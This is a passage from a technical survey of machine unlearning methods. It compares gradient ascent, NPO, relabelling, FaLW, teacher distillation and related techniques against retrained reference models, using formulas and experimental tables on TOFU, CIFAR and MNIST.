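The formula does not include the retrained model's probability, so the unlearned model matches that probability only by chance or through tuning. For an example that starts at 0.99 and should end at 0.70, $\gamma = 3.75$ is right. With the same setting, an example that starts at 0.999 stops at 0.96.

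A large $\gamma$ makes the stopping point almost zero. Dong and colleagues unlearned memorised passages from GPT-Neo, a small language model, and measured how many three-token sequences from the passages the model still reproduced. The score fell from 0.202 to 0.111 with $\gamma = 3$ and to 0.019 with $\gamma = 10$. Raising $\gamma$ to 30 lowered it only to 0.013, as one would expect if the targets were already close to zero.

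### The order of the arguments

KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping its arguments changes the gradient but not the minimum. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) studied this in masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens, using the visible text on both sides. Predicting each hidden token is again a classification problem. An earlier method for these models trains their predictions toward an "anchor", the original model's prediction when the question is hidden.

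Write $p$ for the model's probabilities and $q$ for the anchor's. The two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j-q_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_j} = p_j\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

With the anchor first, the gradient is the difference between probability and target, but with the anchor last, it nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain. The table shows this for two tokens when the true token has probability 0.10 under the anchor.

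| $p_c$ | Push with the anchor first | Push with the anchor last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The difference comes from which distribution each divergence averages over. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ weights tokens by the anchor's probabilities, so it grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero on a token that is likely under the anchor. Because $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ weights tokens by the model's probabilities, such a token contributes almost nothing, and the loss levels off at $-\log q_c$. In the middle of the range, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ can push harder than $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

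Garber and Tirer fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on TOFU and then unlearned a tenth of the authors with each order, keeping every other setting the same. They tracked the true token's probability at 7,211 positions in the forgotten answers.

| Epochs | Mean $p_c$, anchor first | Mean $p_c$, anchor last | Share above 0.9, anchor first (%) | Share above 0.9, anchor last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
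| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.951 | 50.1 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 0.412 | 0.705 | 11.2 | 55.9 |
| 6 | 0.365 | 0.555 | 8.3 | 36.0 |
| 9 | 0.366 | 0.552 | 8.5 | 35.5 |

The first epoch matches the calculation well, because anchor-last training left nearly all the confident predictions in place. The calculation doesn't explain the later epochs, where the runs levelled off at different heights even though both divergences have the same minimum. Garber and Tirer attribute this to the network's non-convex loss, which can keep a run far from the minimum. A step size that shrinks late in the run could also produce a plateau.

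Neither run approached zero. In this experiment the anchor had access to part of each answer, so it would have predicted many of the hidden tokens correctly. Garber and Tirer's full method puts the answer first and hides all of it from the anchor. With that method, their LLaDA model gave an empty reply to 72% of the TOFU questions about forgotten authors.

### Where fourteen methods end up

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) compared fourteen unlearning methods with retrained references, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and removing a tenth of the TOFU authors. It measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the true token minus that of its strongest competitor. The margin was taken at the position in each answer where the model was most uncertain, then averaged over answers.

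The margin ended above the retrained reference in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size. The table shows five of the methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not use the original model's probabilities.

| Method | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
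| GradDiff | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| JensUn | −0.56 | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| UNDIAL | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.47 |

A margin of −4.01 means the strongest competitor is typically 55 times as probable as the true token. After NPO on the smallest model, it was about 8 times as probable. The one exception, the largest model after GradDiff, had also lost most of its general knowledge.

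By this measure the methods under-forget, the reverse of the usual prediction. The margin depends on the competitor as well as on $p_c$, but Yin and colleagues also report the average log-odds of the true token, which depend on $p_c$ alone. These averages are above the reference in 40 of the 42 cases. However, each model has its own most uncertain position, so the models are partly judged on different tokens, and an average can hide individual tokens that fell very far. On the smallest model, the least probable true tokens had probabilities between $10^{-13}$ and $10^{-5}$. Eight of the fourteen methods are NPO or close variants of it, so the count is weaker evidence than it would be from fourteen independent methods. The study also provides little evidence about Yu and colleagues' formal claim, which concerns methods that use only the forget set.

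Yin and colleagues attribute the result to a balance between the forgetting and retain losses. Under NPO and JensUn, the forgetting loss pushes a token's probability down less strongly as that probability falls. The retain loss continues to oppose it because questions about forgotten and retained authors share much of their wording. Of the two-word sequences in the forget set, 44% also occur in the retain set. Training settles where the two effects cancel, and more epochs would not move that point.

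If the model cannot tell the forgotten photograph from its retained lookalike in the earlier sections, NPO lowers their shared true logit at the rate $W(1-p)$, and the retained photograph raises it at the rate $\kappa(1-p)$, where $\kappa$ is its relative weight. The two cancel when $W = \kappa$. For $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, this happens when $p$ has dropped to a third of its starting value, whereas plain ascent would have continued to zero. Because $W$ shrinks as $p$ falls, retain data can stop the decline. The stopping point may still be below the retrained model's probability, which in this example would be near 1 for both photographs.

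The theorem in the paper has the same gap. It assumes that the retain loss keeps the average log-odds above some floor, and concludes that the margin stays above the reference if the floor does. Yin and colleagues confirm from measured log-odds that this holds in 34 of the 42 cases, which supports the conclusion but not the proposed cause. They acknowledge that GradDiff and UNDIAL have no push that fades to zero with $p_c$. Both methods still end in the same region on the smaller models, though UNDIAL's target is enough to explain its result.

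Their remedy adds a hinge loss, which measures how far the margin $m$ exceeds the reference's margin at the same token:

$$\frac1s\log\big(1+e^{s(m-m_{\text{ref}})}\big)$$

With $s = 5$, the push on the true logit is close to 1 whenever the margin is well above the reference, however small $p_c$ has become. It is one half at the reference and under 0.01 one unit below it. In practice the margins fell much further. On the smallest model, the average margin ended about 31 units below the reference, and a standard score for general usefulness fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The models resisted relearning better, though. After an attacker retrained them on twenty forgotten examples, the overlap between their answers and the other forgotten answers was 0.18 instead of 0.41. The hinge is therefore useful against an attacker, but it is a poor way to match the retrained model because it replaces a small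 error in one direction with a huge one in the other.

### A formula for the gap to retraining

In October 2026, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derived how far several methods end from the retrained model. Their formula is exact for linear regression, where the loss is the squared error. For GradDiff with weight $\rho$ on the ascent term, the difference in predictions on any set of inputs $X_a$ is

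$$X_a\theta_\rho - X_a\theta_* = \frac{\rho}{n}\,K_{af}\Big(I-\frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\Big)^{-1}e_f$$

Here $\theta_\rho$ and $\theta_*$ are the unlearned and retrained weights, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $e_f$ contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set. The matrix $K_{ff}$ measures how strongly the forgotten examples affect one another and themselves, after allowing for what the retain set already determines. $K_{af}$ measures the same influence between the forgotten examples and the inputs in question. The gap comes from the retrained model's errors on the forgotten examples, which the inverse matrix amplifies and $K_{af}$ transfers to other predictions.

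With a single forgotten example, let $s = \rho K_{ff}/n$. The unlearned model's error on that example is $1/(1-s)$ times the retrained model's. It is 11% larger at $s = 0.1$, twice as large at $s = 0.5$ and ten times as large at $s = 0.9$. From $s = 1$ onward, the loss has no minimum and the error grows without limit. For any positive $\rho$ that keeps $s$ below 1, the loss has a minimum, but the error there is larger than the retrained model's unless the retrained model already fits the example perfectly.

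Zhao and colleagues do not analyse relabelling, but the same calculation applies to it. The minus sign becomes a plus, and the prediction moves a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way from the retrained model's output to the wrong label, or a third of the way at $s = 0.5$. Relabelling with full retain-set training therefore has a stopping point at every $\rho$, again past the retrained model.

Some methods in the analysis, such as NPO and SimNPO, change the weight on each forgotten example. Some project the update to remove directions that would disturb the retain set. For methods with no retain loss, such as pure ascent, plain inner products between examples replace the two $K$ matrices. None of these changes removes the gap in general.

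Zhao and colleagues' experiment on removing one digit from MNIST shows how much the weights on the forgetting term matter. GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and a projected method all reduced accuracy on the digit to zero, with forget-set losses between 4.37 and 4.40. The reference was the original model trained further on the retain set. The typical difference from its logits on the forgotten images was 0.038 for GradDiff, 0.032 for NPO, 0.009 for SimNPO and 0.509 for the projected method. SimNPO came closest because its setting of $\beta = 2.5$ shrank the weights to about 0.0001, so training relied almost entirely on the retain loss. NPO used $\beta = 0.1$ and behaved much like GradDiff. When the researchers swapped the two settings, the behaviour swapped too. This reference is easy to match without a forgetting term, and a model retrained from scratch would have been a harder standard.

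For networks, the formula is only a local approximation. Zhao and colleagues tested it on solutions very close to the reference, where its predictions for the forget set correlated with the actual gaps at 0.89 to 0.98. It predicted the size of the gaps less accurately, with relative errors between 25% and 84%. They also found that a run starting from the original model can end at a different solution, where the formula fails. This may be why the formula implies over-forgetting while the language models in Yin and colleagues' study mostly under-forgot. A run that starts from the original model and stops early, or settles into a nearby balance, may never pass the retrained model.

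### How far the generalisation holds

The table compares the losses on one example with free logits and no retain set. The last three columns correspond to Yu and colleagues' claims about relabelling.

| Loss | Push on the true logit | Drives $p_c$ toward zero | Pushes harder when the model is confident | Lacks a stopping point above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, wrong labels only | $p_c$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
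| Relabelling, any label, redrawn | $p_c-1/C$ on average | No, to $1/C$ | Yes | No |
| Gradient ascent | $1-p_c$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| CE-U | $p_c$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NPO | $W(1-p_c)$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| JensUn | $\tfrac12 p_c\,r\log\frac{1+r}{r}$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| UNDIAL | $p_c-q_c$ | No, to $q_c$ | Yes | No |
| KL, anchor first | $p_c-q_c$ | No, to $q_c$ | Yes | No |
| KL, anchor last | $p_c\big(\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big)$ | No, to $q_c$ | No | No |
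| Hinge on the margin | $\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(m-m_{\text{ref}})}}$ | Yes, but very slowly below the reference | Yes | Yes, though the push almost vanishes |

The generalisation is too broad. Only wrong-label relabelling and CE-U satisfy all three claims, apart from the hinge, whose push almost vanishes below the reference. With two classes, relabelling and CE-U are the same loss. As Yu and colleagues note, these methods differ mainly in how they compute the gradient, but that difference determines both the strength of the push and the end point.

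The claim about confidence fails for ascent and NPO, two of the most widely used losses. The claim about stopping points holds for every loss here that only penalises the true class or trains toward a wrong answer, but fails whenever the target gives the true class some probability. None of the three claims is enough to predict whether a finished model has over-forgotten, because that also depends on the retain loss, the step size and the length of the run.

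## Methods that stop the fall at a chosen level

To stop the fall in $p_c$ at the right level, an owner needs an estimate of $p_c^*$, the probability a retrained model would give. When no retrained model is available, some methods estimate it from predictions on held-out images, some train a small model on part of the retain set, and some adjust the original model's predictions.

### What a wrong level gives away

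Missing the chosen level affects privacy as well as accuracy. Suppose a model usually gives new cat photographs a true-class probability of about 0.70 but gives a forgotten photograph 0.01. Anyone who can query the model has good reason to suspect that the owner singled out that photograph. A probability of 0.999 would suggest that the photograph still influences the model.

The other classes' probabilities can reveal the deletion even when $p_c$ is right. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) showed this for the removal of whole classes. A model retrained without cars classifies most car photographs as trucks, whereas random labels favour no particular class. The paper's audit uses the logit for the remaining class most similar to the removed one to measure how often images of the removed class look like members of that similar class. A good method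 should match the retrained model's score.

| Removed class and its nearest neighbour | Retrained (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Random-label (%) | SalUn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 and 3 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, car and truck | 90.1 | 76.7 | 35.2 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, beaver and shrew | 74.9 | 56.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 |

The retrained model averaged 95.3% over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and random-label unlearning averaged 49.2%. Both had zero accuracy on the removed class, so forget accuracy could not distinguish them. SalUn uses the random-label loss too but averaged only 9.6%, so the score must also depend on which weights a method updates or how the researchers tuned it.

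Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also ran a stronger membership test, which measures how accurately an unlearned model's predictions can be distinguished from a retrained model's. The test was 96.8% accurate for random-label unlearning, whereas ideal unlearning would reduce its accuracy to chance, or 50%.

A model that matches a retrained one can still leak information about the removed class. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who has only the unlearned model can work out which class is missing. The tests covered four image datasets and five ways of removing a class, including exact retraining. Some attacks examined the last layer's weights, and others examined the model's confidence on synthetic inputs. The table gives average success rates after the removal of one class.

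| What the attacker examines | Random-label (%) | Retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in the last layer's weights | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Synthetic inputs, with full access to the model | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Synthetic inputs, with access to outputs only | 77.4 | 78.5 |

The attacker identified the missing class about as often in the retrained models as in the relabelled ones. The absence of a class is therefore detectable, and a better target for $p_c$ cannot hide it. The lower rates are weaker evidence than they look, because Zheng and colleagues treat 50% as chance but define success as the share of classes that the attacker judges correctly. By that definition, an attacker who answered "kept" for all ten classes would score 90% when one is missing.

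When the forget set consists of scattered examples, every class is still present after retraining, so there is no missing class to reveal the deletion. An unusual $p_c$ is then stronger evidence that examples were deleted.

### Weighting each example's loss

The method that Yu and colleagues propose, FaLW, keeps the random-label loss but multiplies it by a separate weight for each forgotten example. The weight compares the example's current probability $p$ with the probabilities that the model gives to held-out examples of the same class, whose mean is $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

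$$w = 1 + \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\tanh(|z|)^{1/B}, \qquad z = \frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The reasoning is that a forgotten example should look like an unseen one. The weight $w$ approaches 2 when $p$ is far above the mean for unseen examples, which means the model has forgotten too little, and approaches 0 when $p$ is far below it. The exponent contains the balance factor $B$, which is larger for classes with few examples in the forget set, so their weights change more sharply with $p$.

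With $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $B = 1$, an example at $p = 0.95$ gets a weight of 1.94, one at 0.60 gets 1, and one at 0.20 gets 0.04. The push on the true-class logit is $w$ times the usual $p$, which gives 1.84, 0.60 and 0.007. Relabelling therefore still pushes at its ordinary strength at the target. The push fades only below the target and never reverses, much like the margin hinge for language models.

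The two-class equation shows how well this works as a brake. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ fixed and logits that move freely, the times are:

| Fall in $p_c$ | Time under plain relabelling | Time under FaLW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.40 to 0.20 | 1.7 | 25 |

With FaLW, the probability reaches the target sooner, falls about one standard deviation past it with little slowing, and then almost stops. In a run of ordinary length, this works nearly as well as a real stopping point, although the probability tends to settle somewhat below $\mu$.

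The target can be misleading because the algorithm re-estimates $\mu$ from the current model at every batch. If relabelling also makes the model worse at recognising new cats, $\mu$ falls, and the target for the forgotten cats falls with it. Training on the retain set limits this effect, but the weight itself does not.

The second is that all the forgotten examples of a class share one target, while their retrained probabilities differ. Suppose a retrained model would give an easy cat photograph a true-class probability of 0.99. With the numbers above, FaLW gives that photograph a weight of 1.96 and pushes its probability down almost twice as hard as plain relabelling, although the probability needs hardly any change.

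Yu and colleagues added the weights to four existing methods and removed 20% of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18, using a mildly unbalanced forget set. They replaced the weighting in SFRon, another gradient-based method.

| Method | Forget accuracy before (%) | With FaLW (%) | Average gap before | With FaLW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 62.09 | | 0 | |
| Random-label | 47.49 | 62.24 | 5.70 | 1.17 |
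| SalUn | 59.71 | 61.74 | 2.44 | 0.33 |
| SFRon | 65.30 | 62.86 | 2.95 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.22 | 89.68 | 19.07 | 16.47 |

With random labels, FaLW removed nearly all of the error in forget accuracy and raised retain accuracy from 96.99% to 99.97%. The average gap somewhat exaggerates the improvement because the membership score is exactly 100 minus forget accuracy in most rows of the paper's results, so the average includes the same error twice.

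Test accuracy also rose, to 66.46%, four points above the retrained model's. After FaLW, the model therefore recognised new images more often than forgotten ones, which is a small remaining sign of over-forgetting because the retrained model recognised both about equally often.

Gradient ascent improved little because a weight of at most 2 can only halve the long time it takes to lower $p_c$. In the two-class calculation, bringing $p_c$ from 0.99 to 0.50 would take about 26 units of time even at a weight of 2. The added weight also lowered retain accuracy from 96.66% to 90.63%.

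For every class, FaLW needs labelled examples that the model was not trained on. Yu and colleagues name this as its main limitation, since some owners will have no such data. FaLW's results also depend on the estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. When Yu and colleagues replaced the normal distribution behind $z$ with a Beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 as a probability does, the average gap on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.33 to 1.06. They attributed the increase to estimation errors that made the weights fluctuate.

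### A teacher trained on neighbours

A soft label divides the target among several classes, so it changes the prediction the model is trained toward, whereas a weight changes only how strongly the model is pushed toward a wrong label. The best soft label would be the retrained model's prediction. Dolgova and Stich approximate it with Local Teacher Distillation, which trains a much smaller model on the part of the retain set that most resembles the forget set.

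1. Compute the original model's features for every training image, scale them to length 1, and find the average direction of the forget set.
2. Select the retained images whose features lie closest to that direction. The main experiment used 1,000.
3. Train a small network, the teacher, on those images with their correct labels until it classifies 99% of them correctly.
4. Run the teacher on the forget set, keep its three highest probabilities for each image, and rescale them to sum to one.
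5. Train the original model on these soft labels together with the correctly labelled retain set.

The teacher never trains on a forgotten image, so any probability it assigns to the true class comes from retained data. The teacher also gives each image its own target, which FaLW cannot do.

A result for linear models motivates the choice of near neighbours. If the teacher learns from a single retained example $x_s$, the error it causes depends on the part of the forgotten example $x_f$ that does not point along $x_s$. The squared length of that part is

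$$\lVert x_f\rVert^2\big(1-\cos^2(x_f,x_s)\big)$$

A cosine of 0.9 leaves 19% of the squared length unexplained, and a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%. The unexplained share limits the size of the error but does not determine it, because the error also depends on how the retrained weights align with the unexplained part.

Dolgova and Stich tested the method on the CIFAR-100 network from which they deleted half the couches.

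| | Retrained | Random-label | Local Teacher Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy (%) | 47.4 | 73.2 | 53.4 |
| Forgotten couches judged unseen (%) | 71.3 | 84.9 | 69.4 |
| Accuracy on retained couches (%) | 99.7 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
| Accuracy on new couches (%) | 49.6 | 50.2 | 43.0 |
| Average gap | 0 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Time (seconds) | 1,559 | 154 | 227 |

The teacher's labels lowered forget accuracy by 20 points compared with random labels, but made the forgotten images harder for the membership attack to identify. They also reversed most of the damage to performance on the retained couch images. Accuracy on new couch images was seven points lower than with random labels, although the runs varied by about six points. The procedure took about a seventh as long as retraining.

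The choice of neighbours made a large difference. The next table compares teachers trained on different retained images.

| Images used to train the teacher | Teacher's accuracy on the forgotten couches (%) | Forget accuracy after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the forget set | 47.9 | 53.4 |
| Random | 0.3 | 20.0 |
| Farthest from the forget set | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Retrained model, for comparison | | 47.4 |

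A thousand random images include only about five of couches, which is too few for the teacher to learn the class. Its soft labels therefore give "couch" almost no probability, and over-forgetting returns.

The opposite error appeared when the teacher was a small network on top of the original model's features. That teacher recognised 98.5% of the forgotten couches, and forget accuracy after unlearning was 99.4%. The features came from a model trained on the forgotten images, so they already separated those images from other classes. The teacher's size matters much less than whether any part of it was trained on the forget set. Three image networks of different sizes, all trained from scratch on the neighbours, gave forget accuracies between 53.3% and 54.4%.

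Dolgova and Stich also tried leaving out the teacher and building the soft labels directly from the neighbours' labels. Forget accuracy was 83.3% with 500 neighbours and 67.1% with 1,000. Only 250 couches were retained, so they could make up at most half of the smaller neighbourhood and a quarter of the larger one. Even a quarter can be enough for "couch" to rank first among a hundred classes. This would explain why the model still labelled many forgotten couches correctly while the membership attack classified 94.7% and 99.5% of the forgotten couches as unseen.

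The method needs no held-out data and no retrained model. To choose the number of neighbours, Dolgova and Stich take one gradient ascent step on a copy of the original model and check how similar to the forget set retained images must be before the copy classifies them less accurately. The method's main restriction is that it uses a single average direction, which suits a forget set drawn from one class. For scattered examples, they suggest finding neighbours for each example, or grouping the examples and training a teacher for each group, which would take more computation.

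### A shared reference from held-out images

ReGUn, a method from Mirlach and colleagues, gets its soft labels from the original model instead of training a teacher. For each batch of forgotten images, it draws a batch of held-out images with the same number from each class, runs the original model on them, and averages the predictions. That average, $q$, becomes the soft label for every forgotten image in the batch, while a second loss trains the model on the retain set.

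Using the original model is safer here than in the experiment with frozen features, because the method only runs it on images it wasn't trained on. This adds only one forward pass to each training step, and the owner can compute the held-out predictions in advance.

When a batch contains several classes, averaging spreads the probability across them. For example, a batch might contain 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. The original model gives held-out cats a high probability of being cats, but cats make up only a tenth of the held-out batch, so the average probability of "cat" is about 0.10. The same is true of every other class. If the logits moved freely, $p_c$ would settle near 0.10 for every forgotten image, the same end point as relabelling with labels redrawn from all classes.

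Mirlach and colleagues call the target class-conditioned, as opposed to uniform. That description fits a batch from a single class, but in a mixed batch the target is close to the batch's class shares. This helps explain their finding that the original model and a retrained model give similar targets when the forget set is random, since any accurate model would produce nearly the same average. Averaging each class separately would keep the target near the level of unseen images.

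The measured results are nevertheless close to retraining. These are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Share forgotten | Retrained forget accuracy (%) | ReGUn forget accuracy (%) | ReGUn average gap | SalUn average gap | Fine-tuning average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.22 | 95.33 | 1.21 | 1.64 | 2.88 |
| 10% | 94.28 | 96.68 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 2.79 |
| 50% | 90.89 | 93.44 | 1.48 | 2.00 | 2.39 |

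Forget accuracy ended above the retrained model's in every row, so the runs evidently stopped well short of the low target in the batch calculation. The retain-set loss and the length of the run must have helped set the final level. ReGUn had the smallest average gap of the methods tested at 1% and 50%, but at 10% a method based on adversarial examples had a smaller gap of 1.46. Test accuracy was about three points below the retrained model's at 1% and 10%.

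On Tiny-ImageNet with Swin-T, an image transformer, ReGUn had the smallest gap at 10% and 50% and the second smallest at 1%. Like FaLW, ReGUn needs labelled data that the original model never trained on. Mirlach and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the data for this before training. A model owner who had already trained on all their data would have to collect more.

### Redistributing a removed class's probability

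When an owner removes a whole class, the right level for $p_c$ is close to zero, and what remains is to decide where the lost probability should go. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues start from the original model's prediction, set the removed class to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one. The result, $\tilde p$, resembles the target of CE-U, except that it stays fixed during the run. They then tilt it toward classes that resemble the removed one:

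$$q_y \;\propto\; e^{\beta s_y}\,\tilde p_y$$

Here $s_y$ is the similarity between class $y$ and the removed class, calculated from the last layer's weight vectors, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. The values are again rescaled to sum to one. The model then trains on $q$ for the forgotten images and on correct labels for the rest.

The cat photograph has probabilities of 0.844 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and 0.042 for "horse". Rescaling the last two to sum to 1 gives 0.73 for "dog" and 0.27 for "horse". Suppose the similarity scores are 0.6 for dogs and 0.4 for horses. With $\beta = 10$, the tilt multiplies the odds of "dog" against "horse" by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the probability of "dog" to 0.95.

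The tilt is needed because a retrained model favours similar classes more strongly than the original model's leftover probabilities do. Among all distributions with a given average similarity to the removed class, $q$ is the closest to the original prediction in KL divergence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also examined how far $q$ is from the retrained model's prediction. The derivative of that divergence with respect to $\beta$ is

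$$\sum_y q_y s_y - \sum_y p^*_y s_y$$

where $p^*$ is the retrained model's prediction. Increasing $\beta$ therefore helps until the target's average similarity equals the retrained model's, and hurts after that. An owner cannot calculate the best value without retraining, so they fixed $\beta$ at 10 for all their datasets and models. Their test of other values shows how much the tilt changes.

| $\beta$ | Neighbour-class score (%) | Accuracy on the other classes (%) |
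|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2 | 94.35 |
| 5 | 76.1 | 94.37 |
| 10 | 82.1 | 94.28 |
| 15 | 87.8 | 93.78 |
| 20 | 98.6 | 77.67 |

Every row has a target of zero for the removed class and a forget accuracy of 0%. The neighbour-class scores differ because the rows distribute the probability differently among the remaining classes. A very strong tilt also damages the other classes.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the tilted target had an average neighbour-class score of 95.8%, against 95.3% for retraining. Accuracy on the other classes was 94.3%, compared with 94.8% after retraining and 84.7% after random-label unlearning. The method uses only the original training data.

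The tilted target did less well against the stronger membership test, which was right 71.1% of the time. That is far below the 96.8% for random labels, and lower is better, but it is still well above 50%. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set did about as well, at 72.6%, as did SCRUB, a teacher-based method, at 71.9%, even though SCRUB's neighbour-class score was only 10.2%. Matching the nearest class evidently removes one sign of unlearning and leaves others. When the researchers trained only two randomly chosen layers on the tilted target, the test's accuracy fell to 67.7%, the lowest for any method they tested.

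### Label smoothing with gradient ascent

Label smoothing is an older way of softening a target. With smoothing rate $\alpha$, the correct class gets a target probability of $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ and each of the other classes gets $\alpha/C$. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Ordinary training on them would bring $p_c$ to 0.91 and hold it there.

Gradient ascent reverses the direction, so it pushes the model away from the smoothed label. An example at 0.85 would fall, but an example at 0.95 would rise toward certainty. UGradSL, an unlearning method from 2024, instead inverts the smoothing. With a rate of $-a$, the correct class gets a share above 1 and the others get small negative shares. These are no longer probabilities, but the gradient formula still works, and the true-class logit changes at the rate

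$$p_c - 1 - a\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)$$

while every other logit gains an extra $a/C$. Since only differences between logits matter, this is the same as plain ascent with a constant extra push of $a$ on the true class.

The extra push speeds up ascent's slow start. With two classes and $a = 0.1$, $p_c$ falls from 0.99 to 0.50 in 18 units of time, compared with 51 under plain ascent. However, the push persists as $p_c$ approaches zero, so negative smoothing does not stop the fall. It also does not change the competition among the wrong classes. The smoothed label looks like the soft targets of the newer methods, but it does not set a level because ascent moves away from it.

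### Comparison with early stopping

The simplest alternative is to stop ordinary relabelling early. For a random forget set, the owner can stop when forget accuracy falls to the level of test accuracy. In the experiment where FaLW brought forget accuracy to 62.24%, the retrained model scored 62.09% on the forget set and 62.10% on test data, while ordinary relabelling ended at 47.49% on the forget set. The original model must have started well above 62%, so ordinary relabelling passed the retrained model's accuracy on the way down, and frequent enough checks could have shown when to stop.

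Early stopping may have an advantage over a shared target because it preserves much of the difference between easy and hard examples, which a shared target erases. The two invented photographs from the earlier comparison start at 0.999 and 0.80, and a retrained model would give them 0.99 and 0.20, an average of about 0.60. If the owner stops plain relabelling when their average reaches 0.60, at $t = 2.3$, the photographs are at 0.91 and 0.28, each 0.08 from its retrained value. Training both to a shared target of 0.60 would leave each about 0.40 away. A separate target for each example can do better than both methods if the targets are estimated well.

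But further training on random labels lowers accuracy and confidence together, so a stopping time can't adjust them separately. In the couch experiment, random-label unlearning left forget accuracy 26 points above the retrained model's, which suggests that the run should continue. Yet the share of forgotten couches that the membership attack judged unseen was 14 points higher than after retraining, which suggests that the run had already gone too far. No stopping time is likely to fix both errors. The teacher's soft labels brought both measures close to the retrained values.

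An owner who prefers plain relabelling could also use the teacher's accuracy to decide when to stop, because the teacher recognised 47.9% of the forgotten couches, close to the retrained model's 47.4%. Dolgova and Stich used the teacher in much the same way to check the settings of their own method, and found the same range of settings as with the rule they had used for every method.
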